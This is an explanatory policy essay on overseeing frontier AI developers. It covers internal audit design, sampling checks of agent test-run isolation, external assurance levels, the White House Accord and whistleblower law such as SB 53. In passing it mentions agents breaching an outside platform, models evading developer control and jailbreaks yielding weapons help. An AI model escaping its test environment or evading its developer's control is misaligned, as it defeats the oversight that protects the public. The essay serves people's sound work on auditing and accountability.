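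The sample plan allots 100 days of auditors' time each to the capability test and the classifiers, and 80 to incident response. At about 220 working days a year, these three audits would occupy one auditor full-time and a second for about a quarter of the year. The auditors also have to work in parallel, because one person working alone on the classifiers would not finish before the company released its next model.

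During fieldwork, the auditors ask whether a control would work if everyone followed it, and whether people do follow it. For incident response, they would read the written procedure, interview the team, examine past incidents, and perhaps watch an exercise. In the sample, they find that the logs do not keep enough of a user's conversation for a proper investigation, and that the company deleted important data on its normal schedule before investigators got to it. They rate the finding as medium. Without these records, the company may fail to learn how an incident happened and may suffer the same one again.

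The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days. Management replies with a planned change to its procedures, a first-quarter deadline, and a named owner in information security. The plan is subject to legal review, which is reasonable because privacy law may limit how long the company can keep conversations, but management could also use the review to justify missing the deadline.

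Before closing this finding, the auditors should therefore test whether the fix works, rather than just accept a revised policy document. They could pick a conversation that the system flagged 60 days ago and ask the security team to produce it.

If the team can't fix a problem, the chief audit executive would take it to the responsible executive, and then to the audit committee if the executive did not act. If management decides to leave the problem unfixed, perhaps because the lawyers objected, the directors should know who accepted the risk and why, so that they can overrule the decision. Urgent findings should skip most of these steps. An auditor who discovers during fieldwork that outsiders can access an unreleased model should tell the board that day and finish the report later.

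### Keeping the auditors independent

In the design that Gomez and colleagues describe, an in-house audit team reports to the board, sits apart from the product and safety teams, and has no incentives tied to the development or release of models. They do not discuss who should appoint, pay or dismiss the chief audit executive. If the chief executive can dismiss the chief audit executive, the auditor's job is most at risk when they find something serious. Only the board's audit committee should therefore be able to appoint or dismiss them. The committee should also set the team's budget, since an executive who can't dismiss the auditors could still leave them with too few people to do the work.

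Pay is an awkward problem because so many people in AI hold shares in the companies they work for. A chief audit executive with a large shareholding would lose money by delaying an important release. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor from an outside firm hold no direct equity in the company under audit. A developer could apply the same rule to its chief audit executive and pay entirely in cash, with no bonus for launches or revenue. The salary would have to be high, since a researcher who took the job would be giving up equity that could become very valuable.

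A company that outsources internal audit can still get rid of its auditor by not renewing the contract, so the board should hold that contract as well. In other industries, auditors consider their independence at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that a specialist auditor may struggle to stay below that level because there are so few frontier developers.

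Auditors who come from the teams they check need a cooling-off period, during which they cannot audit their former work. Suppose the period is a year and an engineer moves from the evaluation team to internal audit. By the time she can audit that team, the company will have released about three more major models, and much of her knowledge will be out of date. A shorter period would keep her knowledge more current but might leave her judging tests she wrote.

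Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for outside auditors that could also work for internal audit. People who have recently left a developer could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. A former engineer could explain how the test software works, for example, while someone else decides whether the team used it properly. There should also be a rule for auditors who move to the teams they audit, since an auditor who hopes to join the model team soon has a reason to go easy on it.

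All of this depends on a board that is independent of management. If a founder effectively chooses the directors, their sole power to dismiss the chief audit executive offers little protection.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a developer tests agents, which are models that take actions on a computer by themselves, and requires staff to verify before each test run that the agent cannot reach outside networks. The 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, shows why a company would want this check. Suppose this developer logged 20,000 runs last quarter, and an auditor picks 25 at random and finds proof of verification for every one.

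If a fraction p of all runs had no verification, the chance that 25 random runs would all have been verified is (1 − p)²⁵. By convention, the auditor rules out any value of p that would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. So after a clean sample, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above 11% at 95% confidence, but not one just below it, which could mean more than 2,200 unverified runs.

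The auditor needs 59 clean runs to bring the limit down to 5%, because 0.95⁵⁸ is slightly more than 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁹ is slightly less. A limit of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and 0.1% takes almost 3,000. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives the approximate limit. If staff skipped the check on 5% of runs, a sample of 25 would still come back clean about 28% of the time.

If all 59 sampled runs are clean, a board can conclude that staff usually follow the rule, because a company where they routinely ignored it would almost certainly have failed the test. But one unverified run may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 2 of the 20,000 runs were unverified, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them only about 0.6% of the time, and no practical sample can be relied on to find failures that rare.

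The calculation also doesn't cover everything that could go wrong in the 59 runs. A run may have proof that someone verified its isolation even though the isolation failed, because the person may have ticked a box without checking or checked the wrong setting. The auditor can also sample only the runs that appear in the log. To look for missing runs, the auditor can compare the log with records of computing use, which Brundage and colleagues propose as a way to detect undisclosed training runs. If the machines were busy on a night with no logged activity, the auditor should ask for an explanation.

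Increasing the sample is therefore a poor use of the auditors' time beyond a certain point. Software could check whether all 20,000 runs have a verification entry. The auditors could then focus on the most dangerous runs, such as hacking tests with the most capable models, and try to reach the outside world from inside the test environment. The results would show whether the isolation can fail where failure would matter most, but not how often staff skip the check in general, because the auditors would choose these runs for their danger.

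One unverified run among 59 raises the upper limit to about 8%, but a single failure can be more useful than the percentages because the auditor can investigate how it happened. If the auditor finds that the software skips the check whenever an engineer restarts a run, the company can find every restarted run and fix the cause.

A careful auditor would write that a random sample of 59 runs included none without verification, that up to 5% of runs might still lack it, and that the sample provides almost no evidence about rare failures or about whether the verification itself is reliable. These findings fall far short of showing that "network isolation is effective."

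### How outside reviewers fit in

Brundage and colleagues think that internal auditors alone are not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. They propose that third parties audit developers as whole companies, with access to confidential information, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much anyone can rely on the result. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

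| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to one system, some documents, interviews with key staff | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, wider interviews | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
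| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The January 2026 paper "Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

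For example, outside auditors would check the network isolation rule differently at each level. At AAL-1, they might read the rule and accept the company's assurance that staff follow it. At AAL-2, they could check a sample of runs, much as the internal auditor did. At AAL-3, they would see the runs as they happened, and at AAL-4 they would look for evidence that someone had falsified the records.

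An internal audit function can reach some of the information available at AAL-3 much sooner, because its members already work inside the company. But it can't give outsiders the same assurance, because outsiders would have to trust the company's employees. External auditors can also compare developers, and they find things that insiders have missed or left alone. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release, and the developers then fixed them.

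Internal auditors have an advantage over outside reviewers in deciding where to look. Brundage and colleagues warn that an outside reviewer may correctly conclude that a company's main product is well protected but never learn of a riskier model that staff use internally. An internal audit function that keeps a complete list of the company's models and systems could share it with outside reviewers, who should then look for omissions.

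Auditors use the term coordinated assurance for an arrangement in which everyone who checks a risk agrees on who will cover which part, and relies on someone else's work only after testing some of it. For network isolation, engineers could verify that each run is isolated, the risk team could review exceptions every month, and internal auditors could test a sample of runs every quarter. Once a year, an outside firm could repeat the tests on 20 of the runs the internal auditors had passed, and test some others that it chose itself. Between visits, the internal auditors could make sure that management had dealt with the firm's findings.

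Coordination can also create false confidence. If the software that starts each run writes "verified" in the log by default, all four groups may read it and reach the same wrong conclusion. A board should ask how many independent sources of evidence it has, as well as how many people have approved. In this case, one attempt to connect to the internet from a test run would be better evidence than another review of the log.

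### The White House Accord as a design

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which adopts a similar structure. The companies commit to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the document is voluntary and carries no penalties.

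Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a commitment that each company will "empower an internal team" to make sure that its controls and monitoring work properly and that someone remedies any problems. The signatories do not specify who appoints the team's leader, or whether the team must be separate from the people who run the controls. Making the team responsible for remedies could weaken it as an auditor, because it would later be checking its own work. It would be safer for management to fix problems and for the auditors to test whether the fixes work.

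The external commitment is similarly open-ended. As the National Law Review points out, the signatories set no standards for the auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and did not promise to publish the results. A company could satisfy the commitment with a three-week test of one model or a year-long examination of the whole organisation.

OpenAI's first agreements under the accord give outside evaluators considerable access, including to source code, training data and researchers. The assignments that ITPro describes cover the behaviour of models and the safeguards that monitor them, but not how the company decides to release a model or whether its board hears about objections. Unless a later agreement covers those questions, examining them falls to the internal audit team.

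## How whistleblower protection is designed

An employee can tell the board or a regulator about a release decision that auditors never examined, but may stay silent for fear of retaliation. A law, contract or company policy that protects whistleblowers has to specify which reports qualify, who may make and receive them, and what happens if the employer retaliates.

### The four principles of the "Right to Warn" letter

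Eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024, six of them anonymously. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have few duties to share it, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Staff could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the company that might be causing the problem. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

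1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits a person has already earned.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with any of these recipients or with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
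4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories conceded in the fourth principle that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first, but held that until then they should remain free to go public. This gives a company a reason to build a good channel, because it would hear about most problems before the press does. However, the letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed.

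The main proposals for legislators are the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* and a best-practice guide by Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders, published the guide in July 2026.

| Design choice | The 2024 letter | Institute for Law & AI | Ganz and Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
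| Subjects | Any concern about risk | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to health, safety or national security | Breaches of law; dangers to health, safety or national security, however they arise |
| People | Current and former employees | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers, outside testers | Also board members, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower |
| Recipients | Board, regulators, an independent organisation, the public | A designated government office or hotline | Managers, the board, regulators, police, members of Congress |
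| Contracts | No bans on criticism over risks | No waiver of protection | No waiver of protection |
| Going public | Yes, if other processes fail or no adequate one exists | Warns that dangerous details could spread | Yes, at least when danger is imminent |

The Institute sees whistleblower laws mainly as a cheap way for the government to gather information, which helps explain why it prefers a secure government office. Ganz and Koch pay more attention to how employers can retaliate against workers, so they call for protecting more people and offering more remedies.

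### Lawful dangers and honest mistakes

A rule that protects only reports of lawbreaking is fairly predictable, because a lawyer can check whether the conduct was illegal. But much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. The Institute imagines a company whose tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help with making a biological weapon. If the company released the model without breaking any law, the rule would not stop it from firing an employee who told the government.

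The usual remedy is to also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase from the law that covers US federal employees. But experts disagree about how dangerous AI models are, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that such a danger may be hard to prove. She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would remove the need to prove the danger, but someone who thinks the whole industry is reckless could use it to justify disclosing almost anything.

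Legislators can also set a threshold of deaths or monetary damage and list the ways the harm might come about. The Institute objects that such a list can leave out serious cases. For example, a model that helped terrorists make and use conventional explosives might threaten hundreds of lives and still fall outside a list limited to cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological or similar weapons.

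Protection could also cover reports that a company has broken its own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, warn against making such a breach a condition of protection, because a company could then reduce its exposure by promising less. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, avoid most of this problem by making broken public commitments one ground for protection alongside illegality and serious risk, so staff at a company that had promised nothing would still be protected if they reported a serious risk.

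A bill before the US Congress would protect a report of danger only if the company had failed to respond appropriately. In the paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want to remove this condition because the whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and an employer could defend itself by pointing to a cosmetic measure.

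People who report a danger may be wrong about it. Ganz and Koch would protect anyone whose belief was reasonable, meaning that a person with similar expertise in the same circumstances would have believed it too. Suppose an engineer reports that a model has broken out of its test environment, but she was misled by a faulty log. She keeps her protection if other engineers would have read the log the same way. The Institute suggests a good-faith standard, which requires only that she was honest. This standard is easier to meet, but it also protects sincere people who have no evidence.

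Ganz and Koch would protect whistleblowers regardless of motive. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found a moral motive in at least 87% of their cases and a grudge in at least a third, so many whistleblowers had both. If protection depended on motive, employers could attack the whistleblower's character and avoid discussing the danger.

### Who can claim protection

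A whistleblower law that covers only employees and contractors can exclude outside evaluators, who may see a developer report only its favourable test results. Gitau and colleagues explain that evaluators' organisations often test models under unpaid partnerships, so the evaluators have no employment or contracting relationship with the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

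Bommasani and colleagues caution that wider coverage costs more, because a company may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. Using written agreements to define coverage keeps that cost manageable, since the company knows who has signed one, but it excludes researchers who test public products without an invitation.

A developer can also punish an outside tester by suspending their account, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason for suspension, but a company could use the same terms against someone who found an embarrassing flaw. Protection for evaluators is therefore incomplete unless it covers loss of access.

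Reporting dangers is a safety researcher's job, so an employer might argue that a researcher who wrote an alarming test report was doing ordinary work and not blowing the whistle. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect this "duty speech". The objection is that almost everything a safety team writes could then count as a protected disclosure, and managers might hesitate to dismiss even an incompetent researcher. The seriousness of this problem depends on what the employer has to prove.

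### Who may receive a report

Bullock and Arnold argue that a government office with secure procedures would reassure companies that their secrets are safe and whistleblowers that someone will use their information. Without one, a report could reach an official who doesn't know what to do with it. Ganz and Koch add that any agency receiving reports needs access to technical experts.

The Institute suggests that, if companies fear for their trade secrets, the law could protect only reports to the designated office. This would be a mistake if it also removed protection from people who go to their managers first. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last report outside it. A law that covered only the last report would leave many people unprotected when the company could most easily fix the problem.

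A longer list of outside recipients gives employees an alternative if one agency is slow or uninterested, but it increases the risk of a leak. Requiring every recipient to follow the same security procedures would reduce that risk, though it may be unrealistic for the offices of individual members of Congress.

### Anonymity when four people have seen the document

Suppose an anonymous report quotes a memo that only four people have read. With no other information, management would give each of them a 25% chance of being the source. If one of them objected to the release at a meeting, management may think that person is five times as likely as each of the others to be the source. The objector's chance is then 5/8, or about 63%. If management rules out one of the others because they were on leave, it rises to 5/7, or about 71%.

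An encrypted form cannot keep a manager from working out who made a report, because the content narrows down the source. The manager can also pass someone over for promotion without proof that they made the report. If the evidence is an internal memo, the employee is safer leaving it out and describing the danger in terms that dozens of colleagues could have used. Investigators can then ask for a large set of documents that happens to include the memo.

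Hastings-Woodhouse suggests having a surrogate represent an anonymous dissenter at meetings. The surrogate can hide the dissenter's voice and manner, but if the surrogate answers a question whose answer only four people know, that suggests the dissenter is one of the four, just as the memo does.

Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because the employer can claim not to have known who made the report. Beri and Baker suggest that some whistleblowers use their own names for this reason. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in their sample sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it. The sample comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, so it probably underrepresents people who stayed anonymous. Ganz and Koch would protect anyone the employer suspects of reporting, which would also help the three innocent readers of the memo.

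The "Right to Warn" letter calls for anonymity that staff could verify. For example, an outside provider could run the reporting system so that nobody at the company could look up the sender. Smaller details also matter, such as who can see attendance at training on internal whistleblowing. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, a former insider reports that managers automatically learned who had taken part.

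### An internal report, step by step

Suppose an engineer learns that a model failed a biological weapons test and that the summary for the board left out the failure. She submits a report through the company's internal channel. Ganz and Koch want the channel to be independent of executives and the legal team, preferably with the board in charge. Lawyers whose job is to defend the company may see the report mainly as a liability. The recipient confirms that the report arrived, ideally within seven days, the limit in the European Union's whistleblowing directive. If the engineer is anonymous, she also needs a way to receive and answer questions.

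The recipient then triages the report, deciding how urgent it is, who should see it, and whether anyone it accuses would normally handle it. If the launch is on Friday, the recipient should call a director the day the report arrives. If the head of safety wrote the summary, someone else should choose the investigator. The recipient should also record the reason for closing any report so that others can review the decision.

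An independent investigator then secures the test records, before anyone can change them, and compares them with the summary. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure like that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements. Ideally, its members have relevant expertise and work outside the employee's chain of command. She suggests that internal auditors could serve on a similar panel at a government-run AI project. She prefers a procedure that tries to resolve the disagreement over one that only informs leaders of it. In the engineer's case, the panel would have to decide whether the missing result made the summary misleading.

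The engineer should get updates during the investigation. Ganz and Koch recommend them monthly, and the EU directive requires substantive feedback within three months. Three months is most of the usual gap between major releases, so a concern about an imminent launch needs a much earlier answer. Feedback lets the engineer correct a misunderstanding, appeal the finding, or decide to contact a regulator. Ganz and Koch believe the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the expectation that nothing will happen.

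The directors should receive the finding and management's response. In Ganz and Koch's design, the directors see all disclosures and responses every quarter, and ideally staff can report to them directly. AIWI suggests tracking complaints of retaliation, appeals, and how many people left after making a report. For example, if five of the eight people who made reports last year have left, compared with a tenth of other staff, the directors should find out why.

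### Proving retaliation and repairing the harm

An employer that dismisses a whistleblower usually gives another reason, such as poor performance. The employer also holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Ganz and Koch therefore recommend a two-step test. The employee has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer then has to provide "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

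Gitau and colleagues would add a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise. This helps an employee who can point to suspicious timing but has no incriminating email. An employer could wait until day 91, when the employee would have to rely on the ordinary test.

A successful claim can lead to reinstatement, compensation and payment of legal fees, but these may come late. According to Wilson and colleagues, the US government took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett. They want to let whistleblowers go to federal court if the Department of Labor has not decided within 180 days. Gitau and colleagues also want temporary court orders that keep people in their jobs during the case.

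When whistleblowers at frontier AI developers are compensated for retaliation, the award has to include lost equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing that engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Courts may consider the future value of shares too speculative to award, so Gitau and colleagues want the law to name equity as part of compensation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that staff often cannot sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, which gives the company power over people who have already left.

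Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to remain and work while a complaint is pending, because money awarded years later would not help someone who had already had to leave.

They also suggest fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue and prison sentences for individuals who knowingly retaliate. Their reasoning is that a rich company can treat compensation as a business expense. But heavy penalties could make managers afraid to discipline anyone who has made a report, even when the report is weak or the person's work is poor.

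### What an employee stands to lose

If an employee has $2 million in equity and a 30% chance of losing all of it to retaliation, the expected loss is $600,000. A remedy that restores the full amount half the time would reduce the expected loss to $300,000. These probabilities are invented, but the $2 million is about what Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

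The result depends heavily on the chance of retaliation. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, although these were famous cases and may be unusually bad. Doubling the risk to 60% brings the expected loss with the same remedy back to $600,000, which cancels out the remedy's benefit.

Delay also makes the remedy worth less. If the employee considers $1.10 next year to be worth $1 now, then $2 million restored after four years is worth about $1.37 million today. This raises the expected loss with the remedy from $300,000 to about $395,000.

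Ganz and Koch would ideally double back pay. If the doubled pay included equity, and a court awarded $4 million half the time, the employee's average loss would be zero. But they would still have a 15% chance of losing $2 million with no compensation, which may be intolerable for someone with most of their savings in the company.

The calculation leaves out legal costs, immigration problems, and damage to the person's career and health. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample. Beri and Baker also cite research on 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems. Even if a company never retaliates, a report that delays a profitable model may lower the value of the employee's own shares. The calculation also omits the reasons to speak up, including the harm to other people that a report might prevent.

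### Contracts that discourage reporting

A non-disclosure agreement forbids someone from sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if it relies on public facts. Companies have a good reason for non-disclosure agreements, but they can't use trade secrets to justify non-disparagement agreements.

The Institute wants legislation to state that no contract can waive whistleblower protection. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that silence whistleblowers, but employees can't be sure a court will do so and may stay quiet. Gitau and colleagues would go further and make it unlawful to impose an agreement that staff could reasonably read as a ban on reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, already has such a rule for reports made to it.

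The objection to banning agreements that stop staff from reporting dangers to the authorities is that a company could break the ban through careless drafting without silencing anyone. The Institute considers it less controversial to make such agreements unenforceable. That protects staff who know the law, but a ban also gives the company a reason to write a contract that other staff can understand. The company could easily add one plain sentence saying that staff may report dangers to the authorities.

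### Paying for reports

Beri and Baker propose a government office that would pay AI whistleblowers a share of any resulting fine. They suggest that, unless the fines are very large, this share should be higher than the 10–30% the SEC pays, because employees may be giving up lucrative careers.

Rewards may attract false reports. Beri and Baker argue that these do little harm if the office has enough staff to reject them. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and 47 people received awards. Payment might also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, but experiments on this have produced conflicting results. The reward must be smaller than the fine, or a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit.

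Rewards paid as a share of a fine would do little to expose the lawful dangers that the "Right to Warn" signatories had in mind, because if no law has been broken, there is no fine to share. Beri and Baker also warn that companies could use a very generous reward programme as a reason to resist audits. They would consider excluding auditors from rewards, since auditors already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing.

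### What employers need to protect

An overly broad whistleblower law could help companies steal from their competitors. The Institute gives the example of a company that hires a rival's employee to obtain model weights and research secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, the rival would have no remedy, and developers would have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

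A whistleblower often doesn't need to reveal trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues distinguish between a company's safety process, which may be a trade secret, and its findings, which may not be. An employee can say that a model failed a weapons test without revealing how the company trained it. If the evidence does contain trade secrets, Wilson and colleagues would allow the employee to show it only to the authorities.

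*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement for checking compliance with treaties. The two sides would agree in advance what staff may disclose, such as a general description of a violation and enough information to investigate it. Staff could report in person at a secure building, but they could not send models, data or code outside a system that protects confidentiality. A domestic regulator could use similar rules, because an inspector can examine the weights at the company and does not need a copy.

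Employers also have reason to fear mistaken reports, which can delay a release and damage the reputation of someone who did nothing wrong. A confidential investigation can clear that person before colleagues hear the accusation. The reasonable-belief standard excludes deliberate lies, but an employee who expects to be dismissed could still report a real, minor problem to gain the 90-day presumption. The employer can defend itself with records showing that it planned the dismissal before the report. One drawback of placing such a heavy burden on the employer is that a small company with poor records might lose even if it acted honestly.

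A trusted internal channel also benefits the employer. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, argues in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that publishing a whistleblowing policy shows staff they have internal options before they consider going to regulators or the media.

### Whether to protect people who go public

The report by Wilson and colleagues would not allow a whistleblower to disclose trade secrets to the public. Ganz and Koch, who coauthored it, recommended in 2026 that the law protect public disclosure at least when there is an imminent and material danger to health or safety. They acknowledged that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States.

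Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if the authorities or the company failed to act within a reasonable time, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. They would not protect the disclosure of classified information. Without such a rule, they argue, an employee whose report has led to no action must either keep using channels that don't work or lose all protection. They also see public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely while insiders could still raise the alarm.

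The argument against protecting public disclosures is that nobody can take them back. The employee may be wrong, outsiders may be unable to check the claim, and the details may themselves be dangerous. The exception for employees who expect official channels to be futile or to lead to retaliation is also very broad. Fear of retaliation is common, so many employees could reasonably claim the exception before contacting anyone, and official channels would no longer come first.

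A narrower rule could meet most of these objections. It would set a deadline for regulators to respond, with a shorter one for emergencies, and protect the disclosure of only what the public needs to know to understand the danger. If the regulator missed the deadline, a researcher could tell a newspaper that the company had released a model after it failed a weapons test, but could not publish the prompts that made it fail.

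## What the law requires and whom it protects

Federal law in the United States does not generally protect whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and states have added their own laws. The Institute for Law & AI considers California's law the most important for frontier AI developers because most of them are headquartered there. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers many industries, and the EU's AI Act extends it to AI.

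To compare these laws, suppose an engineer in San Francisco helps run the computers on which a large developer trains its models. She learns that a new model, after a little jailbreaking, can guide a moderately skilled attacker through shutting down a hospital's computer systems. Her colleagues expect attackers to get past the safeguards easily, but the company decides to release the model anyway. The company's safety framework and American law both permit the release, and its public statements about the tests are accurate. The engineer objects to her manager, then writes to a government authority, and finally shows the test results to an outside evaluator.

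The example adapts one from *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). In the original, the company also misrepresents its test results. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might find a charge to bring after a disaster, but they consider it highly uncertain that the company has broken the law. The engineer is in a weaker position than the employee in their example because her company has not lied.

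### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects public and private sector employees who report a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, and it forbids employers from adopting rules that prevent such reports. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a report counts even if the recipient already knew about the violation.

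An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for lost pay and other losses, under the same two-step burden of proof Ganz and Koch recommend. The court can also award legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. By the pay figures Gitau and colleagues cite, the maximum penalty is slightly less than a week's pay, including equity, for the median engineer at Anthropic.

Section 1102.5 doesn't protect the engineer, because she checked and found that the release breaks no law. The statute requires reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, so it would protect a colleague who reasonably but wrongly thought the release was illegal. The engineer might still rely on the judge-made rule that an employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that violates public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether that rule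 will apply.

The engineer would be safer reporting to an authority in Illinois or New York than in California. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York's general whistleblower law has a similar provision, but the belief must be reasonable. Neither state wrote these rules with AI in mind.

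### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large frontier developers" and have additional duties.

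The law protects certain employees who reasonably believe that their company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second ground covers some activities that are lawful. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

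A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities would qualify, but an engineer who runs the training computers would not, even if she sees the same test results. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an early version of the bill would have protected contractors too, but the legislature removed that protection.

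Suppose the engineer persuades a colleague on the testing team to make the report for her. He is a covered employee, but he also needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

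- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Shutting down a large hospital could seriously injure more than 50 patients. But in this case a human attacker is following the model's advice, so the colleague's report probably falls outside the list. SB 53 would protect him if the tests showed that the model could run the attack by itself, although the harm to patients would be much the same.

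SB 53 also helps employees whom it doesn't cover directly. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking either rule now violates state law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. If the company's framework had forbidden the release, that section would have protected the engineer when she went to her manager and to an authority. SB 53 has closed part of the gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified in 2025, when a developer could breach its own safety policy without breaking any law.

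Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report these problems anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger. Protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is harder to show, so an honest employee with little evidence could use the channel correctly and still lose a retaliation case.

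An employee could also report to the wrong agency. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, but SB 53's list of protected recipients includes only the Attorney General and federal authorities. An employee who reports a violation of law to the Office can rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

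An employee who sues under SB 53 has the same favourable burden of proof as under section 1102.5. The court can award legal fees and can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

### Federal securities law

Two federal statutes protect people who report that a company has deceived its investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules. They may report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can win reinstatement and back pay.

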